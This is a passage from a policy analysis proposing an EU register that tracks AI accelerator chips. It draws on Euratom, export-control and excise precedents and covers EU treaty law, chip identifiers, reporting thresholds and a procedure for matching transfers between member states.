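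If the police find a detonator in a car, they can use its code to ask each company in turn who received it next. Server makers already put serial numbers on their machines, so a similar duty for accelerators would be fairly cheap. But this kind of tracing starts only after someone finds the item. If a box disappears between two companies and neither reports it, their records can go uncompared for years.

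### Radioactive sources

After internal border checks ended on 1 January 1993, radiation protection authorities no longer knew which radioactive substances were entering their countries. The European Communities' *Council Regulation (Euratom) No 1493/93* (1993) gives this loss of information as the reason for a new reporting system. That system is the closest precedent for tracking AI chips within the single market, although the radiation authorities were trying to recover information they used to have.

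The strictest rules are for sealed sources, which are capsules containing radioactive material that hospitals use to treat cancer, for instance. Before a Belgian supplier sends one to an Italian hospital, the supplier needs a written declaration from the hospital that the hospital meets Italian requirements for storing and using the source. The hospital sends the declaration to the Italian authority, which stamps it to confirm that it has taken note. The hospital then sends the stamped declaration to the supplier. One declaration can cover repeated shipments of similar sources between the same two parties for up to three years.

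Nobody confirms the delivery. The supplier reports to the Italian authority within 21 days of the end of each quarter, listing its customers, the number of deliveries and the total radioactivity of each type of material. A source delivered on 2 January needn't be reported until 21 April. Because the report gives totals, the authority can't use it to track a particular source. The data stay in Italy, and the Commission's role is mainly to circulate a list of the national authorities.

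Oddly, the Belgian supplier reports to the Italian authority, which has no direct power over it. If the supplier stopped reporting, the Italian authority would have to ask its Belgian counterpart for help, and the regulation provides little detail on how to do this beyond a general duty to cooperate.

### Dual-use items, including some chips

The EU's export controls are in *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). Article 11 covers transfers between member states, and its effect depends on two lists. Annex I, the longer list, contains the items that need a licence to leave the EU, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*. Annex IV is a short selection of the most sensitive items, which also need a licence to move between member states.

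The headings in the EU's Annex IV include stealth technology and cryptanalysis (code-breaking), and the annex also covers most nuclear items. It has no entry for general-purpose computers or processors, so a company can normally send AI accelerators from Austria to Germany without a licence.

As an exception, a member state may require a licence to transfer other dual-use items within the EU if the sender knows that they will end up outside it and that the export would need a licence. Luxembourg does this, according to Guichet.lu's *Transfer of dual-use items*, and decides within 60 working days of receiving a complete application. Austria requires authorisation only for Annex IV items, according to *Intra-Union Transfer of Dual-Use Items* from its economy ministry, BMWET. A dealer who knows that a server is going on to a buyer in Asia could thus need a licence to send it to Germany from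 Luxembourg but not from Austria. A dealer who sells to a German shell company without knowing where the server will end up needs no licence in either country.

Article 11 also requires the seller of an accelerator listed in Annex I to state clearly on sales contracts, order confirmations, invoices and dispatch notes that the accelerator is subject to controls if exported from the EU. The seller must keep records of the transfer for at least three years and show them to the authorities on request. The warning may stop an honest buyer from exporting a chip by mistake, but nobody sends a copy to a central office.

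Whether a product is on Annex I depends on the model. One long-standing entry covers whole computers and measures calculations with 64-bit numbers, which matter for weather forecasts and physics simulations. The score is the number of such calculations per second, in trillions, multiplied by 0.9 or 0.3 depending on the type of processor. The threshold is 70. An H100 manages about 34 trillion, so even with the lower multiplier a server with eight of them is over the line:

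8 × 34 × 0.3 ≈ 82

AI models mostly use numbers much shorter than 64 bits, and Nvidia has cut 64-bit performance in some newer chips to make room for what AI needs. Eight of Nvidia's B300s together perform only about 10 trillion 64-bit operations per second, for a score of at most 9, although they are far faster than H100s at AI work. On this test alone, the better AI server would not be controlled. The EU added some advanced computing circuits and assemblies to Annex I in 2025, so sellers have to check each model against the current list. A register that used an export control list to define its scope might also have to change whenever the list did.

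### What one member state could do alone

If the Netherlands acted before the EU did and ordered companies to report every accelerator they sent to another member state, the order would conflict with Articles 34 and 35 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). These ban restrictions on the quantity of imports and exports between member states, and all "measures having equivalent effect".

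The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the ban broadly. In *International Fruit Company* (1971), it ruled that member states can't require import or export licences for trade with each other, even as a formality. In *Dassonville* (1974), it extended the ban to trading rules that hinder trade indirectly or only potentially.

A duty to report before dispatch looks a lot like a licence, particularly if the company has to wait for a reference code. Reporting afterwards is less of a burden, but it can still count as a restriction. In *Kieffer and Thill* (1997), which arose from a Luxembourg prosecution over missing Intrastat declarations, the Court accepted that even those statistical forms restricted the free movement of goods. It upheld them because they served the single market and didn't burden companies too heavily. But the Intrastat rules were EU law, and the same justification couldn't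 apply to a purely Dutch form.

The Dutch government could make a reporting rule more likely to pass the legal test for exports by applying it to every move, including those within the Netherlands, such as from Rotterdam to Utrecht, because the test is stricter on rules that burden exports more than domestic trade. The 1993 regulation on radioactive sources follows the same principle by requiring checks to be part of the ordinary controls that apply throughout a country.

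The government could also use Article 36, which permits restrictions for reasons such as public security if they are proportionate and aren't disguised protectionism. A close precedent is the *Richardt* case (1991), in which a French company wanted to send Moscow American equipment for making memory circuits. When its flight from Paris was cancelled, the equipment went by road to Luxembourg for another flight, and customs officers there seized it because it had no transit licence. The Court accepted that a country's external security could justify requiring a licence for strategic goods, but doubted whether confiscation was always a proportionate penalty.

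A Dutch reporting duty wouldn't necessarily be illegal, but the government would have to defend it in court. The possibility that a server might one day leave Germany is a weaker justification than a machine being on its way to Moscow. The government also couldn't avoid this problem by creating a chip tax with its own version of EMCS, because the excise directive lets member states tax other products only if this creates no border formalities in trade between them.

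Even if the Dutch won, their register would record only the Dutch side of each transfer. Dutch law can require the seller in Rotterdam to report a shipment, but not the buyer in Poznań to report receiving it. If Poland passed its own law with different deadlines and product codes, companies would have twice the paperwork, and the reports still might not match.

### An EU law under Article 114

Article 114 TFEU allows the EU to harmonise national laws in order to establish the single market or make it work better. The Parliament and a qualified majority of member states can pass these laws, so no single government has a veto. Such a law could impose the same reporting duty on both sides of a transfer, with a single format and set of deadlines, and forbid member states from adding their own forms.

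A law based on Article 114 has to remove real obstacles to trade or noticeable distortions of competition, or prevent obstacles that are likely to arise. In 2000 the Court of Justice annulled an EU ban on tobacco advertising because the article's predecessor didn't give the EU a general power to regulate the market. If a law meets the test, security or public health can also be a major reason for it. In 2019 the Court rejected a Czech challenge to tighter EU firearms rules, which were based on Article 114 and had an obvious security purpose.

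The explosives directive rests on Article 114. So does the computer system behind EMCS, under *Decision (EU) 2020/263 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020). The tax rules rest on Article 113, as Parltrack records, and changing them requires unanimity. The EU kept the two apart on purpose. A recital in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)341* leaves tax matters to the tax legislation and presents the computer system as an improvement to the single market. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2018)341* (2020), the system should also simplify the movement of goods and let member states monitor it in real time.

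This is a helpful but limited precedent for a chip register. Traders in vodka already had to deal with tax authorities, so an electronic system could simplify their paperwork. A company that moves accelerators from the Netherlands to Poland has no such paperwork, so a register would add some, and the EU would have to explain how this helps trade.

The best argument for an EU register is probably that national registers are coming and would be worse. The case for a single EU law would be strong if France and Germany were each drafting a register with different definitions of an accelerator. But if no member state was planning its own rules, a court might well see the EU register as a security measure presented as a single-market measure. Legislators would therefore need evidence of what governments intended to do, not just a general statement that national rules might diverge.

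Lawmakers might consider basing the law on Article 207, which covers trade with countries outside the EU and is the basis for the Dual-Use Regulation. Article 11 of that regulation shows that an export control law can include some rules on transfers within the EU, but those rules support the export controls. A duty on every holder to report its accelerators, including those that never leave Finland, would be much harder to present as external trade policy. The Treaty on European Union also leaves national security to the member states, so the law would presumably have to exempt chips used by armies and intelligence services.

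### Would it be too much?

An EU law must also be proportionate, meaning it must be suitable for its purpose and no more burdensome than necessary. Companies could reasonably object to a reporting duty on this ground. Most holders of accelerators do not intend to smuggle them, but all would have to report so that the authorities could catch a few smugglers. The reports would reveal how much computing power each company had and when it was expanding, which competitors would want to know. The EU also has milder options, such as more inspections of exporters or a duty to keep records and show them on request, like the one for explosives.

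The argument for mandatory reporting is that milder options can't replace it. Export inspections come too late for a chip that disappeared two owners earlier, and records kept only by the companies don't reveal that anything is missing. Matching the two companies' reports can reveal this, but only if both have to report. The Court accepted a similar argument in *Kieffer and Thill*. It found the Intrastat forms proportionate even though they covered a very wide range of harmless goods, partly because the rules spared smaller businesses much of the work.

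This reply is much stronger for reporting than for prior approval. A company that files a short electronic notice can move its server the same day, while one that needs a permit may wait for weeks. The wait is justified for explosives because a mistake can kill people immediately. For ordinary servers moving between two known data centres, it would be hard to show that a notice wasn't enough. The law could also restrict who sees the data and exempt small holders below a threshold, although every exemption would leave some accelerators unrecorded.

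### Why Euratom's powers stop at nuclear material

The Commission's existing powers under the Euratom Treaty can't be extended to AI accelerators. The treaty's safeguards chapter covers ores, source materials and special fissile materials, each of which the treaty defines. An accelerator is none of these, and the EU institutions can use only the powers that the treaties give them.

Euratom's safeguards powers don't cover GPUs, since they don't even cover all radioactive material, such as the cobalt sources used in hospitals. The 1993 regulation on radioactive sources is a Euratom law, but it is based on Articles 31 and 32 of the Euratom treaty, which concern health protection. Its preamble refers to safeguards as a separate regime for special fissile materials.

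Article 203 of the Euratom Treaty lets the member states unanimously create new powers for unforeseen cases, but these must serve one of the Community's objectives, which concern nuclear energy. Adding AI chips would mean amending the treaty. Every member state would have to ratify the change, so a single parliament could block it, whereas a law under Article 114 TFEU could pass with several governments opposed.

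The EU could still copy Euratom's methods into an ordinary law, including monthly reports and matching shipments with receipts. Enforcement powers would take more negotiation, because the Commission inspects and penalises nuclear operators itself, while laws under Article 114 usually leave inspections and fines to national authorities.

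## What a chip register would count and who would report

An EU law on accelerators would have to define what to count and which company reports it. Researchers have proposed chip registers for American export controls or international treaties, and their proposals give some idea of what an entry in an EU register could contain.

### Earlier proposals

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests recording each chip's unique identifier, the company that bought the chip, and the place or country where it is in use. It credits the idea to two papers from 2023.

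In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) want the US export control agency to keep a central list of chips' serial numbers and owners, so that it can pick chips at random and ask to see them. They would ideally include chips resold from third countries, but doubt that every foreign government and reseller would cooperate. An EU register would have less of this problem within the EU, because an EU law could bind resellers in all 27 member states.

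Other researchers propose registers that cover more of a chip's life. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes recording each chip's owners, transfers, location and declared use from the factory onward. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) extends the record to the chip's destruction and compares such a register to nuclear accounting. It rates the register as feasible in the near term, partly because few plants make advanced chips.

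An EU register would have to start later, at customs, and it could leave out the declared use. That entry would soon be out of date, because a company can train a model on an accelerator in the morning and use it to answer customers' questions in the afternoon. It would also reveal more commercial secrets than the chip's location does.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements and found a register of chip locations in seven. Their table lists the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues as the exception, but its database would also record locations. People who write about such agreements therefore largely agree that a register is useful. A Polish data-centre company that had to report its chips would need more detail, starting with what counts as one chip.

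### Die, chip, board, server or rack

A die is a single piece of silicon. The manufacturer seals one or more dies into a package, usually with fast memory beside them. Most people call this package, which sits on a board, a chip.

Racks and servers are the easiest to count, but they are poor units for a register. If a company takes the eight boards out of a server and sells them, the empty server keeps its serial number and still counts as one. A count of servers would also miss ordinary repairs. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which physically replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a gigafactory with 75,000 chips would replace roughly 340 a year.

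Boards are a better unit to count, because companies order, label, ship and replace accelerators as boards. But a skilled workshop can remove a chip from its board and solder it to another. Workshops in China have done this with gaming GPUs to double their memory.

Dies are too small a unit for the register to count. Nobody can inspect one without opening the package, or resell it separately afterwards. The number of dies also varies by model, with one in Nvidia's H100 and two in its newer B200. Nvidia counted dies when it announced a future rack as the NVL144 in 2025, but counted packages when it called the same rack the NVL72 in 2026.

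The packaged chip is the best unit to count because it is the smallest part that still works as an accelerator after someone has dismantled everything around it. Each register entry could also list the board and server that contain the chip, so that staff can find it.

### Serial numbers and keys

Manufacturers print a serial number on each board and usually also store it in the board's electronics. The printed label can be read by anyone, even when the board is in a box, but it is easy to replace with a new one. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly shipped real servers to China and showed inspectors dummies with copied serial-number stickers.

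Modern AI chips also contain a unique secret cryptographic key. To check a chip's identity, an inspector sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key, and the inspector checks the signature with the matching public key. The secret key never leaves the chip, so someone who copies the label, or even the public key, can't produce a valid signature. The chip has to be switched on, so this method can't check chips packed on a pallet in a warehouse.

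The different identifiers matter most when someone repairs or rebuilds a machine.

| What happens | Server's serial number | Board's serial number | Chip's key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A technician replaces a faulty board, including its chip | Same | New | New |
| A workshop moves the chip to another board | Same, if it goes back into the same server | New | Same |
| A technician moves the boards to another server | New | Same | Same |

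Only the key stays with the chip in all three cases. In the first, the key goes to the repair shop with the faulty chip. A register could use the board's serial number for everyday reports and the key when a chip's identity is in doubt. The manufacturer would have to give the register the public key for each serial number. Older accelerators may have no usable key, and for those the register would have to rely on the label.

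### Counting chips and weighing uranium

Plants that handle loose uranium have to keep estimates of their measurement errors. If a plant's scales are accurate to 0.1%, its measurement of 10,500 kg could be off by about 10 kg, so a theft of 3 kg could go unnoticed.

A list of chips has no such margin, and inspectors can compare serial numbers as well as totals. If they find the right number of chips but three aren't on the list, three registered chips must be missing. The cause could be theft or just an unreported repair.

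Lists have errors too, but these are easier to recognise. If a clerk mistypes one character of a serial number, the count will show one missing chip and one unregistered chip whose numbers differ only in that character. Barcode scanners would prevent most of these mistakes.

When a chip really is missing, officials know which one it is, which they can't know with 3 kg of missing uranium powder. They can look up the chip's model and last holder, and if police in another country find it years later, its key will identify it.

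### Adding up unlike chips

A simple count treats a six-year-old accelerator and a new one as equal. Euratom has a similar problem with plutonium and natural uranium, and solves it with the effective kilogram. A register could weight each chip by its speed compared to a reference chip, such as the H100:

H100-equivalents = sum of (number of chips of each type × speed of that type ÷ speed of an H100)

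This table applies the formula to an invented site with 3,000 accelerators. The speeds are the manufacturers' published figures for 16-bit calculations, which are common in AI training.

| Accelerator | Number | Trillion operations per second, each | Relative to H100 | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia A100 | 400 | 312 | 0.32 | 126 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,000 | 989 | 1 | 1,000 |
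| Nvidia H200 | 600 | 989 | 1 | 600 |
| AMD MI300X | 200 | 1,307 | 1.32 | 264 |
| Nvidia B200 | 800 | 2,250 | 2.28 | 1,820 |
| Total | 3,000 | | | 3,810 |

The B200s are about a quarter of the chips but almost half of the computing power.

The rules would have to specify which speed to use. Manufacturers often advertise a figure twice as high as the ordinary one, which assumes that the chip can skip half of the calculations. A company that used this figure for its B200s and the ordinary one for the H100 would double the B200s' weight. The model name alone isn't specific enough, because the H100 sold as a plug-in card is about a quarter slower than the version in the table.

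The length of the numbers used to measure a chip's performance matters even more. Nvidia's B300 counts as about 2.3 H100s with 16-bit numbers but about 0.04 with the 64-bit numbers in the older export control test. The register's operator would need to choose a format that reflects AI work and review that choice every few years, since newer chips do more of that work with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers.

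Even with a sensible format, the weighting leaves out memory and networking. The H200 gets the same score as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, and can read it over 40% faster. This matters when a model is answering users, because the chip often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. Similarly, a rack that links 72 chips closely can run models that would be slow on nine separate servers with eight chips each, but both would have the same total score.

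For these reasons, the weighted total is useful for setting thresholds and comparing sites but poor for detecting losses. If someone removed 91 H100s from the site above and installed 40 B200s, the total would barely change, so the account should remain a list of individual chips.

### Who has to report

Euratom requires the operator of a nuclear plant to report the uranium held there, whoever owns it. An equivalent rule for chips would require whoever physically has them to report them. This is simple for a company with its own servers in its own building, but less simple for the many accelerators in shared data centres.

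The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which requires data centres to report their energy use, has definitions that would be useful for a chip register. In a "colocation" data centre, customers rent space and power and install their own servers. In a "co-hosting" data centre, the operator also provides the servers.

In a co-hosting centre, the operator has the chips and should report them. A customer who rents computing time never possesses the chips and would report nothing. If a foreign company rented 5,000 accelerators in Finland over the internet, the register would therefore show the accelerators, their location and the name of the Finnish operator, but not the company renting them.

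Colocation is harder, because the operator may not be allowed to open a tenant's locked cage. The energy rules still require the operator to report, but they let it collect figures from its tenants. For the first two years, they also let it estimate the share of floor area covered by its data on computing capacity. Such estimates are acceptable for energy policy, but a chip register would need actual serial numbers. It would be better to treat the tenant as the holder and have it report its own chips, while the operator reports who its tenants are and how much power each one uses. A tenant that declared 16 accelerators but used enough electricity for 500 would then be easy to spot. If a tenant went bankrupt and left its servers behind, the operator would become the holder.

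The importer would create the first entry for each chip when customs releases it. A reseller with a warehouse would report its stock like any other holder. One that has goods sent straight from supplier to customer could keep records instead of reporting stock, as Euratom's brokers do. Resellers may be the hardest group to reach. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the few major distributors of AI chips, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, sell mostly to a scattered network of smaller resellers.

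A leasing company owns chips but usually doesn't hold them. The register could list the company as the owner, and the company would have to report only if it took the chips back. Repair shops and recyclers would be holders because they have the chips, if only briefly. Recyclers should report each chip they destroy, because otherwise a holder could remove a chip from its account just by calling it scrap.

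### Opening a site account

The site account would be the register's counterpart to Euratom's material balance area. Before the first accelerators arrived, the operator would register its contact details, the site's address and any tenants, and receive a code to use in all reports. Euratom's 200-day notice period would be far too long. A website that issued the code immediately would be enough for most sites.

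The energy rules are also a possible model for defining a site. They require a separate report for each physical location, even within one member state, and from each operator on a shared campus. If the chip register did the same, a gigafactory with halls in two countries would have at least two accounts, and moving a server from one country to the other would be a reportable transfer.

The Commission already has some of the information. Operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment must report each site's owner, operator, municipality and installed power to an EU database every year. The Commission could use these reports to contact operators when the register opens. The law would first have to allow this, because operators supplied the data for energy policy and the rules require the Commission to keep the details of individual sites confidential.

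The database doesn't list accelerators. Its closest measure is a score for the total capacity of a site's servers, based on a standard efficiency test. Operators may estimate the score from a table of ordinary processors (CPUs), so it is probably a poor guide to any accelerators in the same machines.

This seems unlikely to change soon. In September 2026 the European Commission published a regulation introducing energy labels for data centres. A draft from March, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), kept the capacity score and replaced the municipality with a larger statistical region. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July draft, mentions a review by the end of 2028 that could consider performance indicators for computing equipment. That review would be an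 opportunity to ask for the number of accelerators, but not for their serial numbers, which have nothing to do with energy.

The proposed revision of the Chips Act would add even less. If there were signs of a shortage, the European Commission could ask individual companies for information, but only what it needed to deal with the shortage. Companies that had joined the voluntary supply-chain platform wouldn't have to answer.

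### Chips that are already here

A register that covered only new imports would miss every accelerator already in the EU. New chips will eventually outnumber these, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) rejects ignoring existing chips in its proposed treaty because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Exempting old chips would also make export controls harder to enforce, because a smuggler could claim that any unregistered chip was an old one.

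Euratom gives operators in a new member state 30 days to send a list of all the nuclear material they hold. Companies that have never listed their accelerators would need longer, perhaps six months. The Commission could then compare the companies' lists with sales records from manufacturers and distributors.

Suppose the sales records list 10,000 accelerators delivered to EU addresses, and holders declare 9,400, of which 9,100 are in the sales records. The other 300 declared chips probably came from outside the EU second-hand and need only a query. The 900 sold but undeclared chips are the ones to investigate. Some will have been scrapped or legally exported, and some will be in storage at companies that don't know about the register. A period without fines for late declarations would help to find the chips in storage.

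Sales data may be enough to identify the owners of most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million such chips, or about 78%, to the companies that own them. But Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covered only 15% of the chips. Finding a chip's owner is evidently much easier than finding its location, so the EU would still need declarations from holders. It would also need manufacturers outside the EU to hand over records of past sales, which they might resist.

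### Where to set the threshold

A threshold would spare small firms and universities some paperwork. Treaty proposals differ widely on how many chips should trigger oversight. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Scher and colleagues would monitor anything with 16 or more H100s, while two other proposals would regulate from 10^17 and 10^18 operations per second. At the 16-bit speed in the table above, those thresholds equal about 100 and 1,000 H100s.

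The EU's existing 500 kW reporting threshold for data centres falls between these two. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about 1 kW per H100, including the rest of the server, so a site could have almost 500 H100s without having to report its energy use. That is too many to leave out of a register meant to catch smuggling, because a smuggling case may involve a few dozen servers.

A registration threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would be strict. It would exempt a firm with 50 A100s, but not one with a single new server of eight B200s, which count as about 18. The threshold should apply to everything a company and its subsidiaries hold in the EU. If it applied to each site separately, a company could keep 15 H100s in each of 40 offices and leave all 600 unregistered.

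Exempting small holders entirely would create another gap, because a dealer could sell 1,500 H100s to 100 companies in lots of 15 and all 1,500 chips would leave the register. Keeping every chip on the register but requiring less reporting from small holders would be safer. Euratom already does something similar by letting a national authority run a joint account for many small holders. Together they may hold no more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material, and the European Commission must still be able to see what each of them holds. For chips, the national authority could send each small firm a list of its chips once a year and ask it to confirm that it still had them. Otherwise, the firm would only have to report when it bought, moved, sold or scrapped a chip.

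## Recording a transfer from dispatch to receipt

A shared record like the excise system's would suit chips better than Euratom's two monthly reports, because it is faster and lets both companies work from the same list of serial numbers. The illustrative procedure below adds a few of Euratom's rules to the excise model.

### From notice to closure

Suppose a Dutch cloud company sells servers to a data-centre company in Poland, and both have site accounts.

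1. The sender gives notice. It enters the codes of the two site accounts, the serial number of every accelerator and the expected dates of dispatch and arrival. The register's software checks that the accelerators are in the sender's account and that no other open transfer includes them. It immediately issues a reference code and sends the receiver a copy.
2. When the lorry leaves, the sender confirms which accelerators are on it. The software takes them out of the sender's account and marks them as in transit.
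3. Each haulier or warehouse on the route signs a receipt with the reference code and the number of sealed boxes.
4. The receiver reports the date on which the boxes arrived.
5. Within five days of arrival, the receiver scans the serial numbers, accepts the accelerators it has and disputes any that are missing.
6. If everything matches, the software closes the transfer. Otherwise it raises an alarm.

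The sender doesn't need anyone's permission, so the lorry can leave right after the notice is sent. But the company named as the recipient also gets a copy and can object immediately if it hasn't ordered anything, which makes it harder for a smuggler to use an innocent firm as a false destination.

The hauliers' receipts don't mention accelerators, so a driver needn't know that the load is worth millions. Hauliers and senders would keep these receipts and produce them only if something went wrong.

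Lorries break down, so the sender must be able to change the expected arrival date. The European Commission already requires nuclear operators who have given advance notice of a transfer to report changed dates without delay. A chip register would also need to limit how late the new date can be, perhaps to 14 days after dispatch, because a dishonest sender could otherwise keep postponing it.

Accepting an accelerator should mean only that the receiver has it. If it turns out to be faulty, the receiver should still accept it in the register and then open a new transfer to send it back. Otherwise, a dispute over quality would look like a missing chip.

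### The matching rule

The software could apply this rule to every open transfer each night, and whenever a receiver files a report:

```
SENT     = serial numbers the sender dispatched
RECEIVED = serial numbers the receiver scanned
DEADLINE = 5 days after the reported or the expected arrival,
           whichever is earlier

For each serial number:
  in SENT and RECEIVED  -> move it to the receiver's account
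  in SENT only          -> keep it in transit
  in RECEIVED only      -> hold it and look up its last account

If SENT and RECEIVED are identical:
  close the transfer
Else, if the receiver disputes the delivery or DEADLINE has passed:
  alert both companies and both national authorities
```

The rule compares lists because totals can match even when one board has been swapped for another. The software could suggest corrections for likely typing errors, but one of the companies should confirm them. Manufacturers may number their boards consecutively, so a number that looks like a typo could belong to a different board.

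The deadline depends on both the expected arrival date and the arrival date the receiver reports. If it depended only on the receiver's report, a lorry that never arrived would not trigger an alarm.

### One missing server

The Dutch company sends 1,000 accelerators to Poland on 28 March, in 125 servers holding eight each. The shipment arrives on 3 April, as expected. The Polish company finds only 124 servers, so it accepts 992 accelerators and disputes the other eight. The national totals in this table are invented and assume no other transfers during these weeks.

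| | 27 March | 31 March | 30 April |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands | 20,000 | 19,000 | 19,000 |
| Poland | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,992 |
| Other 25 member states | 175,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| In transit | 0 | 1,000 | 8 |
| EU total | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |

The EU total on 30 April appears correct, even though it includes eight accelerators that nobody can locate. Anyone publishing the total should therefore also publish how many chips are in transit and how many of those are overdue.

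The serial numbers help explain the loss. If all eight missing accelerators belong to one server, a box has probably gone missing. If they come from eight different servers, someone opened the machines. The hauliers' receipts may show where the loss happened, for example if one driver signed for 125 boxes in Rotterdam and the next signed for 124 at a depot in Germany. Nuclear operators must keep a record of how they investigated and resolved a discrepancy, and the two companies could do the same.

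The Dutch company may also find the server on its own loading dock. It would then cancel that part of the dispatch, and the Dutch total would rise to 19,008. If nobody finds the server, the software could return the eight accelerators to the Dutch company's account, and the company would have to write them off as lost. This is arbitrary if the server was stolen in Germany, but it gives the sender a reason to keep looking. The serial numbers should stay on a list of missing chips after the write-off.

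### Forty-eight days or eleven

The table shows where the chips were on each date. Officials would have known much less at the time under Euratom's monthly timetable, with the same deadlines as for the Swedish fuel. On 31 March the register would still have shown 20,000 accelerators in the Netherlands, and on 30 April it might have shown all 1,000 as in transit.

| | Monthly reports | Confirmation within five days of arrival |
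| --- | --- | --- |
| Officials learn of the dispatch | by 15 April | on 28 March |
| Officials learn that only 992 arrived | by 15 May | by 8 April |
| Longest wait after dispatch | 48 days | 11 days |

These are the latest dates. A buyer that has paid for 125 servers will complain on the day it finds 124, and a duty like Euratom's to report suspected losses at once would bring that complaint to the authorities. The deadline matters most when the receiver is careless or dishonest. If the rule allowed five working days, as excise law does, the deadline would move to 10 April or later.

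Eleven days is still long enough to fly a server to another continent, but the driver will probably remember the trip and the depot may have kept its camera recordings. Both are much less likely after seven weeks.

The five-day rule would annoy companies building data centres, because they often receive equipment before the hall has power and don't want to unpack it in a dusty building. The register could let them scan the labels on the boxes first and mark the accelerators as "received sealed". Labels are easy to fake, so this status should be temporary, and the companies would scan the hardware itself when they installed it, within a few months at most.

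### What cancels out

The register needs an equation for each site account, like Euratom's book inventory:

A₁ = A₀ + I + R − D − X − W

A₀ is the number of accelerators in the account at the start of a period, and A₁ is the number at the end. I is the number the site imported or declared for the first time, and R is the number it received from other EU sites. D is the number it dispatched to other EU sites, X is the number it exported from the EU, and W is the number it scrapped or wrote off.

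A state's total follows the same equation, with each letter standing for the sum over all sites in that state. A server that goes from Rotterdam to Utrecht adds eight to the Dutch D when it leaves and eight to the Dutch R when it arrives, so the two cancel out. A server that goes from Rotterdam to Poland adds eight to the Dutch D and eight to the Polish R, so both national totals change.

For the EU, the register must also count the accelerators in transit, T. With R and D now summed over all sites in the EU:

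T₁ = T₀ + D − R

The EU total, E, is the sum of all site accounts plus the accelerators in transit. Adding the two equations gives:

E₁ = (A₀ + I + R − D − X − W) + (T₀ + D − R) = E₀ + I − X − W

R and D no longer appear, so the EU total changes only when someone imports, first declares, exports, scraps or writes off an accelerator, however often chips move between member states. Without T, the total would have dropped by 1,000 on 28 March and risen by 992 on 3 April.

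Adding T doesn't solve the problem for national totals. The Netherlands could count a server travelling from Rotterdam to Utrecht, because both sites are Dutch. But there is no obvious reason to assign a server on a German motorway to the Netherlands rather than Poland. The Dutch authorities also can't confirm from their own companies' reports that anyone received the 1,000 accelerators.

### A move that nobody reports

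Suppose a company drives five servers from its Dutch site to its own site in Poland and forgets to record the move in the register. The Dutch total is then 40 chips too high and the Polish total 40 too low, while the EU total is correct. The matching rule can't detect the error because there is no open transfer, so someone would have to count the machines at one of the sites to find it.

The company may also discover the mistake itself. If the Polish site later sells one of the servers, the software will reject the notice, because the eight accelerators are still in the Dutch account. A company that moves a lot of hardware would probably find its own errors within months.

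Thieves have no reason to file a transfer notice, so stolen accelerators would remain listed in the Dutch account until the company noticed they were missing or someone counted the stock. If the register copied Euratom's limit of 14 months between counts, the theft could go undetected for more than a year.

### A receipt for chips that aren't there

Matching can't detect a false receipt if the sender and receiver are working together. The Super Micro case is the best-documented example of how this might happen. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and posed as their end user. A logistics firm allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The buyer wanted its records to show that it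 had the servers, so it would willingly have confirmed every delivery in a register.

Even a physical count allegedly failed to detect that servers were missing. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the manufacturer's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors say the team was looking at dummies and the real servers had already gone. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that a broker pleaded guilty in October 2026. A co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty, so a court has yet to test much of this account.

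The European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO) describes similar allegations inside the single market, though they concern textiles, shoes and other consumer goods. It says the goods came from China through ports in Germany, Poland and Slovenia and cleared customs in Slovakia for delivery to Czechia. The Czech companies allegedly sent the lorries elsewhere, and investigators suspect that many of the declared transactions existed only on paper. The companies would presumably still have confirmed delivery if asked.

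A register could make it riskier to lie about receiving chips by requiring a valid signature from each accelerator once the receiver had installed the server. A dummy chip couldn't produce this signature because it requires the accelerator's secret key. But the signature wouldn't prove where the chip was. Someone in China could switch on a server recorded as received in Poland and relay the messages over the internet, so the register would also need a location check or a site visit.

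After a false receipt, the receiver has to account from then on for 2,107 servers it doesn't have. It must either keep up the deception every time the servers are counted or lie again about where they went. This deters an established data-centre company, but is a much weaker deterrent for a shell company whose owners plan to close it within months. The authorities should therefore look hardest at large deliveries to new accounts.

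### Brokers and small lots

Suppose the Dutch company sells its servers to a German broker, who sells them to a Czech broker, who sells them to the Polish data-centre company. The servers go straight to Poland. The brokers never hold them, so the register needs to record only one transfer, from the Dutch site to the Polish one.

The Dutch company may not know where the servers are going, because brokers like to hide their customers from their suppliers and the German broker might send its own lorry to collect the goods. The register could solve this with a delivery code. The Polish company would generate a code for the order and give it to the Czech broker, who would pass it up the chain for the Dutch company to enter in its notice. The software would match the code to the delivery site without revealing the site to the Dutch company, so brokers could still keep their customers secret. If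 nobody in the chain could supply a code, the servers would stay in the Netherlands.

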